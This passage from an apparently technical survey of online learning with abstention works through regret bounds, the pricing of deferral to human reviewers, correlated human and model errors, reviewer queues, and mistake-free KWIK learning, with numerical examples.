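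For example, suppose one classifier always abstains and the other always predicts 1. If every label is 1, the benchmark never abstains, and each question the learner asks the server is wasted. Suppose the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds on such a stream. If the environment instead makes each label 0 with probability 1 in 1,000, the benchmark must always abstain, because the other classifier makes mistakes. But there is a 37 percent chance that the learner's 1,000 questions reveal no 0s, and then it keeps answering 1 and makes about 1,000 mistakes.

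The hidden label causes the difficulty in this example. A learner that saw every label would answer 1 until the first 0 appeared and then abstain, making only one mistake. Gangrade and colleagues also note that the theory of feedback graphs would suggest regret of order T^(2/3) for their game. Their learner avoids that rate because its benchmark never makes a mistake. It can therefore rule out a classifier after seeing it make one mistake, whereas comparing two classifiers that both make mistakes can take many labels.

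For a single price below 1/2 and experts that always answer, the derivation for hidden labels can be run in reverse. The learner now sees the label with the probability that it abstains, which goes to zero as the experts come to agree. To keep the corrected weights under control, it must never let that probability fall below some minimum while the experts disagree. Choosing the minimum to balance the cost of the extra questions against the slower learning gives a regret of at most

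2√(c(1 − c)·T log N / (1 − 2c)).

With 1,000 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.4, the learner asks in at least 0.7 percent of the rounds with disagreement, and the bound is about 5,760. This argument gives only an upper bound, so another rule might have a faster rate.

### Free requests and curved losses

In selective sampling, the learner always predicts and decides separately whether to look at the outcome. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* shows that a learner can skip many outcomes and still have regret of order log N on average. The theorem applies to strongly convex losses, such as the squared loss, which are curved enough to give constant regret without any abstention. The benchmark is still a single expert, and looking at an outcome adds nothing to the learner's loss.

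The learner adds up the squared differences between its own predictions and each expert's. It then requests the outcome with probability

β / √(the smallest of these sums),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1, where β is a constant of order log N. The reason is the negative term in the regret bound for these losses. If the learner has often disagreed with every expert, its regret is already well below zero, and it can afford to learn more slowly.

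Suppose there are 1,000 experts, β is 2.4, and the learner's prediction differs from that of the closest expert by 0.1 in each round. After a million rounds, the smallest sum is 10,000 and the learner requests about one outcome in 42. By then it has requested about 48,000 outcomes, or about 5 percent. But if one expert is clearly the best, the learner's predictions soon match that expert's, so the smallest sum stops growing and the probability of a request stops falling. The learner may then keep requesting every outcome even though it has little left to learn.

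Hiding outcomes does not slow the rate in this setting because the learner can request an outcome whenever it needs one, without a charge. The method should also work when the price of abstaining is below 1/2, though the paper doesn't work out that case. The theorem does not include a price for requests. At 0.4 each, the 48,000 requests in the example above would add about 19,000, far more than the regret of the slow rate.

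### Deferring to a changing pool of people

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers several specialists, human or automated, whose availability and reliability may change. In each round the learner either names a label or defers to an available specialist. It then sees only whether the chosen answer was right and, if it deferred, the deferral cost. It doesn't see how the other specialists would have done, and when there are more than two labels, it doesn't learn the right one after naming a wrong one.

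The cases and the list of available specialists may follow any sequence fixed in advance, but each label is drawn from a fixed probability distribution given the case. The benchmark is the best fixed linear rule for choosing among labels and specialists, so it may defer to a specialist when that helps.

The learner keeps a linear score for each label and each specialist and usually takes the available action with the highest score. In round t, it chooses at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, to gather information about actions it would otherwise neglect. Over a million rounds, it makes about 15,000 random choices. The regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), with a factor that grows with the number of labels and specialists. The theorem assumes that the class of linear rules suits the data well enough for the method's substitute loss to be a reliable proxy for the true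 loss.

Two changes to the original game contribute to the T^(2/3) rate. Letting the benchmark defer is enough to force regret of order √T. The derivation with two experts is an example if deferring means consulting a specialist who is always right and whose fee makes each deferral cost 0.4. The rest of the increase comes from the learner seeing only the result of the action it chose, which is why it makes so many random choices. Dang and colleagues do not prove that T^(2/3) is necessary. They note that an older algorithm reaches √T for a finite set of rules but takes too much computation when the set is large.

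Dang and colleagues also prove a rate of √T under an added condition, which is very restrictive. Give each label a score equal to its probability, and each specialist a score of 1 minus the expected cost of deferring to them. The condition requires one action to hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score in every round, which is 99.9 percent when T is a million. The labels' scores add up to 1, and a specialist's score is at most 1, so no specialist can hold more than half of the total. The leading action must therefore be a label, and in the example all the available specialists together can have a score of only about 0.001. The faster rate thus covers only streams in which the label is nearly certain and deferring is almost as bad as a sure mistake. They describe the condition as a theoretical case and do not claim that it holds in their experiments. For streams on which deferring is useful,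 their guarantee is of order T^(2/3).

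## Setting the price when hard cases go to people

When abstaining means handing a case to a person, the price c has to come from real costs. Suppose a mistake costs M, a review costs h, and the reviewer errs with probability e. A deferral then costs h for the review and, on average, eM for the reviewer's mistakes. The theory counts a mistake as 1, so we divide by M:

c = h/M + e.

The fast rate requires c to be below 1/2, so the fee for a review must be less than (1/2 − e)M, where M is the cost of a mistake and e is the reviewer's error rate. If a mistake costs $100, the fee must be under $40 for a reviewer who errs 10 percent of the time, and no fee is low enough for one who errs half the time.

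### A cheap reviewer and an accurate one

The table compares two reviewers for a system with 1,000 experts and mistakes that cost $100 each. Regret in dollars is how much more the system spends on mistakes and reviews than it would by always following the best expert.

| | Cheap reviewer | Accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee (h) | $5 | $45 |
| Error rate (e) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Abstention price (c) | 0.15 | 0.49 |
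| Regret bound, log N / (2(1 − 2c)) | $493 | $17,270 |
| Regret bound with the corrected learning rate | $839 | $17,615 |

Over a million cases, a system that must always answer has a regret bound of $185,800, and sending hard cases to either reviewer lowers it. The cheap reviewer errs more than twice as often as the accurate one, but the bound with the cheap reviewer is 35 times lower than with the accurate one.

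The accurate reviewer's price is also much more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If that reviewer errs 5 percent of the time instead of 4, c is 0.50 and the fast rate no longer holds. If the error rate is 3 percent, the bound falls to $8,635. For the cheap reviewer, an error rate of 15 percent instead of 10 raises the bound only to $576.

Measuring an error rate of about 4 percent to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 reviews with known answers. At $45 each, they cost about $69,000, four times the regret bound. Estimating the rate from cases the system would have deferred anyway is cheaper.

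The formula assumes that every mistake costs the same. Suppose that missing a disease costs $100 and a false alarm costs $20. If the disease is present with probability 1/6, either answer has an expected cost of $16.67. When labels are drawn with this probability, the slow rate returns unless a deferral costs less than $16.67, including the fee and the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. In general, the limit is ab/(a + b), where a and b are the costs of the two kinds of mistake. It equals M/2 when both cost M.

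### When a fallible reviewer has a fixed price

The loss from a reviewer's mistakes varies, because they affect the system only in some rounds and may be more common in some rounds than in others. The proof by Neu and Zhivotovskiy shows how much this loss can vary while the bound still holds.

Let e_t be the probability that the reviewer errs in round t, given everything that has happened so far, the experts' current predictions and the true label. If the learner defers with probability α_t, deferral adds α_t(h/M + e_t) to its expected loss. At a fixed price, it would add α_t·c. So whenever

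e_t ≤ c − h/M,

the learner's expected loss is no higher than at the fixed price, where it is already at most the mix loss. If this holds in every round, the regret bound for price c still applies. The reviewer's error rate may vary, and it may depend on the past, as long as it stays under the limit.

For the cheap reviewer, c = 0.15 allows an error rate of up to 10 percent. An operator who is unsure how accurate the reviewer is can assume a higher price. Setting the learning rate for c = 0.30 allows error rates up to 25 percent but raises the bound from $493 to $863.

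The condition holds the true label fixed, and the label and the experts' predictions together determine whether the weighted majority is wrong. The reviewer therefore has to be reliable even on the cases that the majority gets wrong, so a low average error rate is not enough to meet the condition.

Suppose 80 percent of a million cases are easy, and the experts and the reviewer always get them right. On the other 200,000, the experts split evenly, and each expert and the reviewer are wrong half the time. The reviewer errs on 10 percent of a random sample of all cases, so the price appears to be 0.15. But the system defers only the hard cases, where the true price is 0.55. It spends $1 million on fees and makes as many mistakes as the best expert, so its regret is about $1 million instead of at most $493.

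A weaker condition is enough when no adversary chooses the labels. Each round with e_t above the limit adds α_t times the excess to the regret bound, and each round with e_t below the limit subtracts α_t times the shortfall. The bound therefore still holds if the reviewer's error rate, averaged over the deferred cases, is below c − h/M, so an operator should measure this average.

The learner can also be misled if it never receives the true label and treats the reviewer's decision as correct. When the reviewer errs at random with probability e, an expert whose true error rate is x appears to have an error rate of e + (1 − 2e)x. At e = 0.10, experts with error rates of 20 and 30 percent appear to have rates of 26 and 34 percent, so the learner can still rank them, though more slowly. But an expert that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reviewer appears to be perfect, and the learner will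 eventually give it the most weight.

### Whether people and models fail on the same cases

If people find the same cases hard as the experts do, the reviewer will make more errors on the cases the system defers. Recent studies mostly find that people and language models tend to find the same cases hard, but the strength of this correlation depends on the task.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. They took the most common answer of three raters for each question. These committees were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The committees' error rate, however, depended heavily on whether the model was right:

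| Questions | Committee's error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 37.5% |
| Model right | 23.7% |
| Model wrong | 63.3% |

The committees' error rate is 63.3 percent when the model is wrong, so the condition for every round fails even if reviews are free. The average over deferred cases might still be low enough. If the model is wrong on half of the deferred cases, and the committees do as well there as on other questions of the same kind, their average error rate is 43.5 percent. But each committee also requires paying three raters. At $5 per rater and $100 per mistake, these fees bring c to about 0.59.

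The raters were crowd workers, and Shi and colleagues chose datasets that were hard for models, so trained reviewers on an ordinary stream of cases may do much better. The human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the model's errors, compared with 0.60 for the errors of a second model, Gemini, so a person adds more new information than another model does.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) selects cases more as a deferral system would. On a mix of knowledge, reading and deception tasks, people were right 49.9 percent of the time. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they were right only 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.7 percent for the model. These questions include a larger share of one hard dataset, but that explains only a few points of the drop. People's error rate on these questions puts the price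 above one half, which is the limit for any number of labels. It does not mean that they did worse than chance, because many of the questions have more than two possible answers.

Results for photographs are more favorable to deferral. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and other legal evidence from AI-generated ones. The correlation between people's and models' correctness was only 0.26 to 0.34. When most models misjudged an image, most people judged it correctly about 55 percent of the time. With that 45 percent error rate, the fee could be as high as about $5 when a mistake costs $100.

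It is hard to prompt a model to make different errors from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information when forecasting. The correlation between human and model errors changed from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

An adversary may also be able to find cases that are hard for both the model and the reviewer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem can lead people and language models to make similar mistakes. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as closely as those people's answers correlated with each other. An adversary who can choose the wording could therefore make a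 case likely both to be deferred and to mislead the reviewer.

### How deferral changes the reviewer

A reviewer whose error rate has been stable may do worse once a system starts choosing the cases. For *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from those a deferral algorithm had passed on to people. One group saw equal numbers of each type, and in the other two groups one type made up 90 percent of the images.

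People did worse on whichever type of galaxy made up most of the images. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time in the balanced group, 62 percent when most images were smooth and 79 percent when few were. The images came from the same pool in every group. After a long run of identical answers, people in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. In the regression, the mix had no significant effect on overall accuracy, only on accuracy for each type.

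For smooth galaxies, e rises from 0.28 in a balanced set to 0.38 in a mostly smooth one. If the fee is $5 and each mistake costs $100, the price of abstaining rises from 0.33 to 0.43, and the regret bound from about $1,020 to $2,470.

Deferral systems can easily create such imbalances. Pesenti and colleagues tested three standard methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training data. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rarer class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but did not test this.

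Reviewers' accuracy may also depend on what they are shown. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong on its own, committees of raters were 20.6 percent accurate with this help and 36.7 percent accurate without it. On questions that Sonnet had got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help. At these rates, the help would lower reviewers' overall accuracy if the model were wrong on more than about 31 percent of the deferred cases. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish that the help caused these differences.

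Xu and colleagues found a better result when people were given two suggested answers. The suggestions raised people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. But the model alone was right 37.7 percent of the time, so the assisted reviewer prevented only 0.6 more mistakes per 100 cases. At $100 per mistake, that justifies a fee of 60 cents per case.

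A system can reduce this influence by recording the reviewer's answer before showing the model's. The operator can then use both answers to measure how often the reviewer catches a mistake.

### Paying for an answer and then correcting it

The price formula assumes that the system adopts the reviewer's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), drops this assumption for numerical forecasts. In each round, the learner has its own forecast and may pay a fee for one from a specialist. If it does, it adjusts the specialist's forecast with a correction rule it fixed before buying. Its loss is the squared error of the final forecast plus any fee.

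Suppose a specialist's temperature forecasts are always exactly 2 degrees too high, the learner's own forecasts have an average squared error of 3, and the fee is 0.5. Using the specialist's forecast unchanged gives a total loss of 4.5 (a squared error of 4 plus the fee), so the learner would do better with its own forecast. Subtracting 2 degrees first reduces the total loss to 0.5.

The learner must work out such corrections from the forecasts it buys. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful specialist looks overpriced. If the learner then stops buying that specialist's forecasts, the corrections never improve. The Response-Aware UCB algorithm limits this problem by giving less weight to early results when it estimates a specialist's value and by adding a bonus for specialists whose value is still uncertain.

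Its regret is at most of order √T log T. The benchmark knows the probabilities and chooses the best specialist and correction in each round. It can therefore buy advice too, so the two-expert example in the previous section would lead us to expect a slow rate. The theorem assumes that the learner sees every outcome and that linear models describe both the best corrections and the resulting errors.

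Montreuil and colleagues tested the algorithm on one synthetic stream and three based on weather records. Its average cost, including fees, was 2 to 7 percent lower than that of the best of seven methods that used purchased forecasts unchanged. On weather data from Jena, they also tested six fees, from about 0.17 to 50 times that. As the fee rose, the share of rounds in which the algorithm bought a forecast fell from 96 percent to 0.1 percent. The algorithm had the lowest cost at every fee, but its lead was small at the highest one, where its cost was 4.174 and that of the nearest competitors was 4.182.

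Most of the improvement seems to come from the corrections. When Montreuil and colleagues added the same correction method to a simpler purchasing rule, that rule did equally well on three of the four streams. The specialists were all programs or simulated sensors, whose biases may be more stable than a person's.

For yes-or-no questions, e should be the error rate after any correction. If a reviewer is wrong 70 percent of the time on one type of case, and the system can recognize that type, reversing the reviewer's answers lowers the error rate on those cases to 30 percent. Shi's committees were wrong on 63 percent of the questions that the model got wrong, but reversing their answers would require already knowing which questions those are.

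### When reviewers have a queue

When a reviewer is busy, each deferral causes more delay than the last, because the new case has to wait and may hold up others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends it to a queue of human reviewers. The reviewers are always right, but the system gets feedback on whether an answer was correct only after the review, and gets none on the answers it accepts.

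The system sorts answers by a confidence level, such as how many of 20 sampled answers agree, and has to estimate the model's accuracy at each level. The KL-PBD algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. It then calculates the best policy for those accuracies, given the current queue and future arrivals. Otherwise, a system whose estimate was too high at one level could stop sending those cases to people, and it would then get no reviews to correct the estimate.

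Cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and regret is measured against the best policy with the same queue, which may also defer cases. For K confidence levels, the regret is of order K log T if the accuracy at each level is clearly different from the thresholds at which the best policy changes its decision. In the worst case, it is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues prove lower bounds that nearly match.

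In the experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, each review cost 0.25, and each round of waiting cost 0.03 per case. The reviewers finished a case in 35 percent of rounds. If they take cases in order of arrival, a new case with b others ahead of it waits (b + 0.65)/0.35 rounds on average. Adding the cost of that wait to the review fee gives the following prices for a deferral.

| Cases already waiting | Abstention price |
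|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.91 |

The price passes one half when three cases are waiting. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound for changing prices still applies to a learner that competes only with experts who never defer, provided it sees every label promptly. The learner defers as usual while at most two cases are waiting, and otherwise copies a randomly drawn expert. With 1,000 experts, if three cases are waiting in 10,000 of a million rounds, its regret is at most 186 mistakes, or $18,600 at $100 each. If three are waiting in nearly every round, the regret bound returns to the slow rate.

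Saketos and colleagues simulated the reviews with the answer keys of two mathematics datasets and MedMCQA, a dataset of medical exam questions. On the mathematics questions, a system that used the share of answers that agreed as the probability of being right was competitive with the learning algorithms. On MedMCQA, the same system had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two Qwen models was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent.

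### What it costs to train a deferral rule

A system that chooses among several specialists may have to pay them during training as well as in operation. The standard method gets every specialist's answer on every training example, so with five specialists charging $5 per answer, 10,000 examples cost $250,000.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, by DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), reduces this to at most one answer per example, or $50,000. The training labels are already known, so the algorithm only has to learn which specialist to use for which case. It starts with a set of candidate routing rules and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each example, it picks one specialist at random, then pays for that specialist's answer with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about using that specialist for the example. Like EXP3-ABS in the previous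 section, it divides each result by the probability of having obtained it.

If some rule fits perfectly, the number of paid answers over T examples grows only like √T, or like log T in a sharper version of the theorem. Otherwise, the number also includes a term proportional to T times the best rule's loss, so the savings are smaller on hard problems.

In tests on ten datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as the standard method. It used about 35 to 40 percent as many answers on problems with two classes and under 30 percent as many on problems with more classes. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one answer per example, which alone cuts the number to half with two specialists and to under 4 percent with 26. The specialists were artificial, and each was always right on one class and guessed at random on the others, a much clearer division of skills than one would expect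 among people.

### Building the system

A fixed cutoff for deferral is easier to explain than a random draw, but it is dangerous if someone, such as a fraudster, can anticipate it. At c = 0.15, an adversary can make any deterministic learner fall at least 75 mistakes, or $7,500, behind the best expert in every 1,000 cases. With random deferral, the regret stays under $493 however long the system runs. But random deferral may treat two people with identical files differently. If cases come from a fixed distribution and do not react to the system, a deterministic rule is safe, as the results for fixed samples show.

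The draw should depend on how the experts' weighted votes divide, because the proof relies on deferring when they disagree. A single model's confidence is a weaker guide. Xu and colleagues found that sending low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy only 0.4 points above the model's own. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human answers. Even with the best routing rule for each, chosen on the test data, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below whichever source was better alone. Perfect routing between Sonnet and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent.

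Disagreement is useful only if the experts fail in different ways, but language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All four of Tan's models missed the same 38.8 percent of the AI-generated images, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. A panel of the four would have been unanimous on those images, so the system would not have deferred. A thousand variants of one model count as 1,000 experts in the regret bound but may rarely disagree. Simple hand-written rules or models trained on other data may be worth including even if they are less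 accurate.

The earlier bound on the number of abstentions is more useful than the regret bound for planning reviewers' time. Suppose the best expert makes 10,000 mistakes in a million cases. At c = 0.15, with the learning rate that this bound requires, the system defers at most about 30,800 cases in expectation. Reviewing that many cases at $5 and ten minutes each would cost $154,000 and take about 5,100 hours. This estimate depends on a guess about the best expert's record, and it covers only the total. If hard cases arrive together, the system may defer nearly all of them for a while. Unless the reviewers have spare capacity, the resulting queue will push the price of abstaining above one half.

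The regret bound limits the system's losses only relative to the best expert's, so the total harm can still be large. In the same example, the best expert's mistakes cost $1 million, and the guarantee allows the system's fees and mistakes to cost $493 more than that. The bound also counts $100 in fees the same as one $100 mistake, so it does not limit how much of the loss falls on the people whose cases the system gets wrong.

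## Mistakes that a price does not prevent

The regret bound adds mistakes and priced abstentions together, so it limits mistakes only as part of that total. Moving the abstentions to the other side of Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound gives

expected mistakes ≤ L* + log N / (2(1 − 2c)) − cA,

where L* is the number of mistakes the best expert makes and A is the expected number of abstentions. With the corrected learning rate, the middle term becomes (1 − c)·log N / (1 − 2c).

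Suppose there are 1,000 experts, c is 0.49, and the best expert errs 1,000 times. The corrected bound allows a total loss of 1,176. A learner with 1,176 mistakes and no abstentions meets it, and so does one with 686 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. The difference would matter a lot to a hospital, but both records count equally under the guarantee.

### A perfect expert and a price near zero

The learner can still make mistakes when the price of abstaining, c, is close to zero, even if one expert is always right. Suppose the other 999 experts are always wrong. As c approaches zero, the printed rule sets the learning rate to 2. In the first round, 99.9 percent of the weight is on the wrong label, so the learner abstains with probability 0.002 and otherwise gives the wrong answer. Its chances of a mistake in the first four rounds are 0.998, 0.985, 0.896 and 0.425. After that, the perfect expert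 has most of the weight, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

The expected number of mistakes is 3.3, close to (log N)/2, which is 3.45. A direct calculation shows that, at this learning rate, the expected number can't exceed 3.7 on any stream with a perfect expert. The corrected learning rate of 1 leads to 6.0 expected mistakes in the same example, because the wrong experts lose weight more slowly.

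The learner errs this often because its probability of abstaining depends only on how the experts' votes divide. The alternative rule for low prices, with regret of at most log N / log((1 − c)/c), abstains more as the price c falls. At a price of one millionth, its expected number of mistakes is at most 0.5 when some expert is perfect. This bound falls very slowly with the price, and halving it to 0.25 would require a price of about one trillionth.

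In money, all these figures scale with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs $5 and the reviewer is always right, so that c is $5 divided by the cost of a mistake. If that cost rises from $100 to $1 million, c falls from 0.05 to 0.000005, but the corrected bound for the original rule rises from $729 to $6.9 million. The guarantee therefore has no upper limit if the cost of a mistake has none.

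### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must not make mistakes. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where a program must distinguish the parts of its environment it has already learned. Their learner may abstain, but every answer it gives must be accurate to within a set tolerance. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of abstentions must also be bounded, however the environment chooses the inputs. The learner sees the true answer only when it abstains.

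For a finite list of N hypotheses and noiseless labels, the simplest such learner is the enumeration algorithm. It answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and abstains when they don't. After each abstention it sees the label and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so the algorithm abstains at most N − 1 times. It never makes a mistake if one hypothesis on the list is always correct.

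In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one particular regular is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two are. With 32 regulars there are 992 possible pairs, so the owner has to abstain on at most 991 evenings. An owner who only memorized the outcome for each group of guests might need to see more than four billion groups.

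The enumeration algorithm can do much better or much worse than its limit suggests. The table compares it with exponential weights at a learning rate of 2 on two streams, each with 1,000 hypotheses. In the first stream, 999 hypotheses are always wrong. In the second, each hypothesis predicts 1 for a different case and 0 for all others. The environment shows 999 of the cases once, all with label 0, and then shows the remaining case, whose label is 1, repeatedly.

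| Stream | Enumeration | Exponential weights with abstention (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 999 hypotheses always wrong | 0 mistakes, 1 abstention | 3.3 mistakes, 1.3 abstentions |
| One case for each hypothesis | 0 mistakes, 999 abstentions | 2.3 mistakes, 5.9 abstentions |

In the second stream, one remaining hypothesis disagrees with all the others on each new case. Enumeration has to abstain because that hypothesis could be right. Exponential weights nearly always follows the majority, which is correct 999 times. It then errs on the last case and needs several repetitions of it before it follows the one hypothesis that disagreed, because its proof does not assume that any expert is perfect.

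For some larger classes, banning mistakes can force a learner to abstain a very large number of times. Li and colleagues give the example of rules that predict 1 only if certain yes-or-no features are all present. With 40 features, a learner that guesses 0 when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that is not allowed to guess can need on the order of 2^20 (about a million) abstentions.

The method also depends on the list containing a perfect hypothesis. If a fight breaks out in the bar even once for an unrelated reason, the owner may discard the true pair, and the remaining pairs may then agree on wrong answers. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this assumption a major limitation and study a version without it. Exponential weights does not need a perfect expert, and the best expert's mistakes enter the bound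 as L*.

Label noise is less of a problem if the learner only has to estimate a probability. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, the learner abstains on the first 185 tosses and then reports the fraction that came up heads.

### Trading a few mistakes for many abstentions

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how many abstentions this avoids. They still assume that one hypothesis is perfect, but the learner now sees the label in every round.

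With k = 1 and 1,000 hypotheses, a simple version has the learner abstain if at least 32 of the remaining hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise give the majority's answer. Each abstention discards at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 31 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, all from the minority, and enumeration finishes with at most 30 more abstentions. Adjusting the cutoff as the list shrinks lowers the limit on total abstentions to about √(2N), or 45.

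The problem has the same structure as the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with a mistake corresponding to a broken egg. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor in turn. A second egg makes it possible to skip floors with the first, because if the first breaks, the second can still be used to test the skipped floors one by one.

For general k, Sayedi and colleagues prove a limit of (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. If the learner may err about log₂ N times, it can follow the majority and never abstain, since each mistake at least halves the list. For 1,000 hypotheses, the limits are:

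| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake cuts the worst-case number of abstentions by about 95 percent, and each further mistake saves far fewer. Whether even the first is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. The next table gives the highest total cost for 1,000 hypotheses, one of them perfect, when each abstention costs $5. The figures for exponential weights and the rule for low prices are upper limits on expected cost.

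| Cost of a mistake | Exponential weights, corrected rate | Rule for low prices | One mistake allowed | No mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $729 | $235 | $325 | $4,995 |
| $10,000 | $69,100 | $9,090 | $10,225 | $4,995 |
| $1 million | $6.9 million | $566,000 | $1,000,225 | $4,995 |

Only the last column does not depend on the cost of a mistake. But when a mistake costs $100, banning mistakes costs about 15 to 21 times as much as the two cheapest methods.

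These algorithms have to examine every remaining hypothesis, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast method for rules that predict 1 if at least one of certain features is present. The learner keeps a list of unresolved features, which are those not yet known to be relevant or irrelevant. It answers 1 if a case has a feature known to be relevant, and 0 if all the case's features are known to be irrelevant. Otherwise, if the case has exactly one unresolved feature, the learner abstains, and the label then shows whether that feature is relevant. If the case has two or more, the learner answers 1, and a mistake shows that all of them are irrelevant. Each mistake resolves at least two features and each abstention resolves one, so with 40 features, a learner that makes 10 mistakes abstains at most 20 times.

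### Unusual inputs in an ordinary stream

A ban on mistakes fails for rules with a real-valued cutoff, because an environment that uses the halving strategy can make the learner abstain forever. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) introduced the model with inserted inputs in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* to deal with such cases. In this model, every label follows one fixed rule, and abstentions count only on ordinary inputs. They consider handing over the decision safer than guessing when, for example, a doctor sees unusual symptoms or a self-driving car meets weather it never encountered in training.

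Cutoffs are easy to learn when abstaining on inserted inputs is free. Suppose the learner answers only when every remaining cutoff agrees. It never errs, and it abstains on an ordinary input only if that input is closer to the true cutoff than every earlier one on its side. At most two of the first i ordinary inputs can be the closest on their side, so, as with a fixed sample, the newest is one of them with probability at most 2/i. Inserted inputs can only narrow the range in which the learner abstains. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 29 over a million rounds, and the learner doesn't need to know anything about the distribution.

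Other classes don't shrink as easily. If each rule assigns label 1 to only one input, the remaining rules disagree about nearly every new input, so the learner has to risk some answers. Goel and colleagues solve this when the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Their learner calculates the probability that the remaining rules can label a small random group of ordinary inputs in every possible way. It answers with a label if being wrong would reduce this probability by a constant factor, and abstains if neither label meets this condition. It abstains on few ordinary inputs, and the expected total of both kinds of error is of order d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues obtained their sharper bound by combining groups of every size into one measure, whereas the earlier method started a new count of mistakes for each size.

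### What the learner loses by not knowing the distribution

If the learner does not know the distribution of ordinary inputs, the errors can grow like √T even for some classes of VC dimension 1. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves this with a large tree in which a hidden path runs from the root to a leaf. The nodes on the path have label 1 and all others have label 0.

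Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and every node has 1,000 children. The environment divides the game into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. In each block, it shows randomly chosen children of one node on the path. Exactly one of that node's children is also on the path, and the environment moves down one level for the next block. One randomly chosen block consists of ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is ordinary.

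When the learner sees a new child in a block where the child on the path hasn't yet appeared, answering 0 is wrong with probability at least 1 in 1,000. If it abstains, the block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the ordinary one, where the abstention counts. Answering 1 is far worse. About 430 such rounds occur in each block, or 430,000 in the game, so mistakes and counted abstentions must add up to at least about 430 on average.

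Both simple policies come close to this limit. A learner that abstains on all these inputs makes no mistakes and has about 430 abstentions that count. One that always answers 0 for an unseen child makes about 630 mistakes and never abstains. Both totals grow in a longer game, because the risk starts again in every block. A learner that has found the path at one level still has no information about which child continues it at the next.

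This is consistent with the constant bound for priced abstention, which holds for a fixed list of experts. If every path in the tree is an expert, there are 1,000^1,000 of them, and log N is about 6,900. A game with more rounds uses a larger tree, so log N also grows, slightly faster than √T.

By changing the number of blocks and children, an adversary can force other combinations of errors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* proves that for some class of VC dimension 1 and any a between 0 and 1, every learner can face an adversary that causes at least T^a/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−a)/2 expected abstentions that count. An earlier method by Goel and colleagues nearly matches this for classes of VC dimension 1, with at most 2T^a mistakes and T^(1−a)·log T abstentions. For a million rounds, the figures are:

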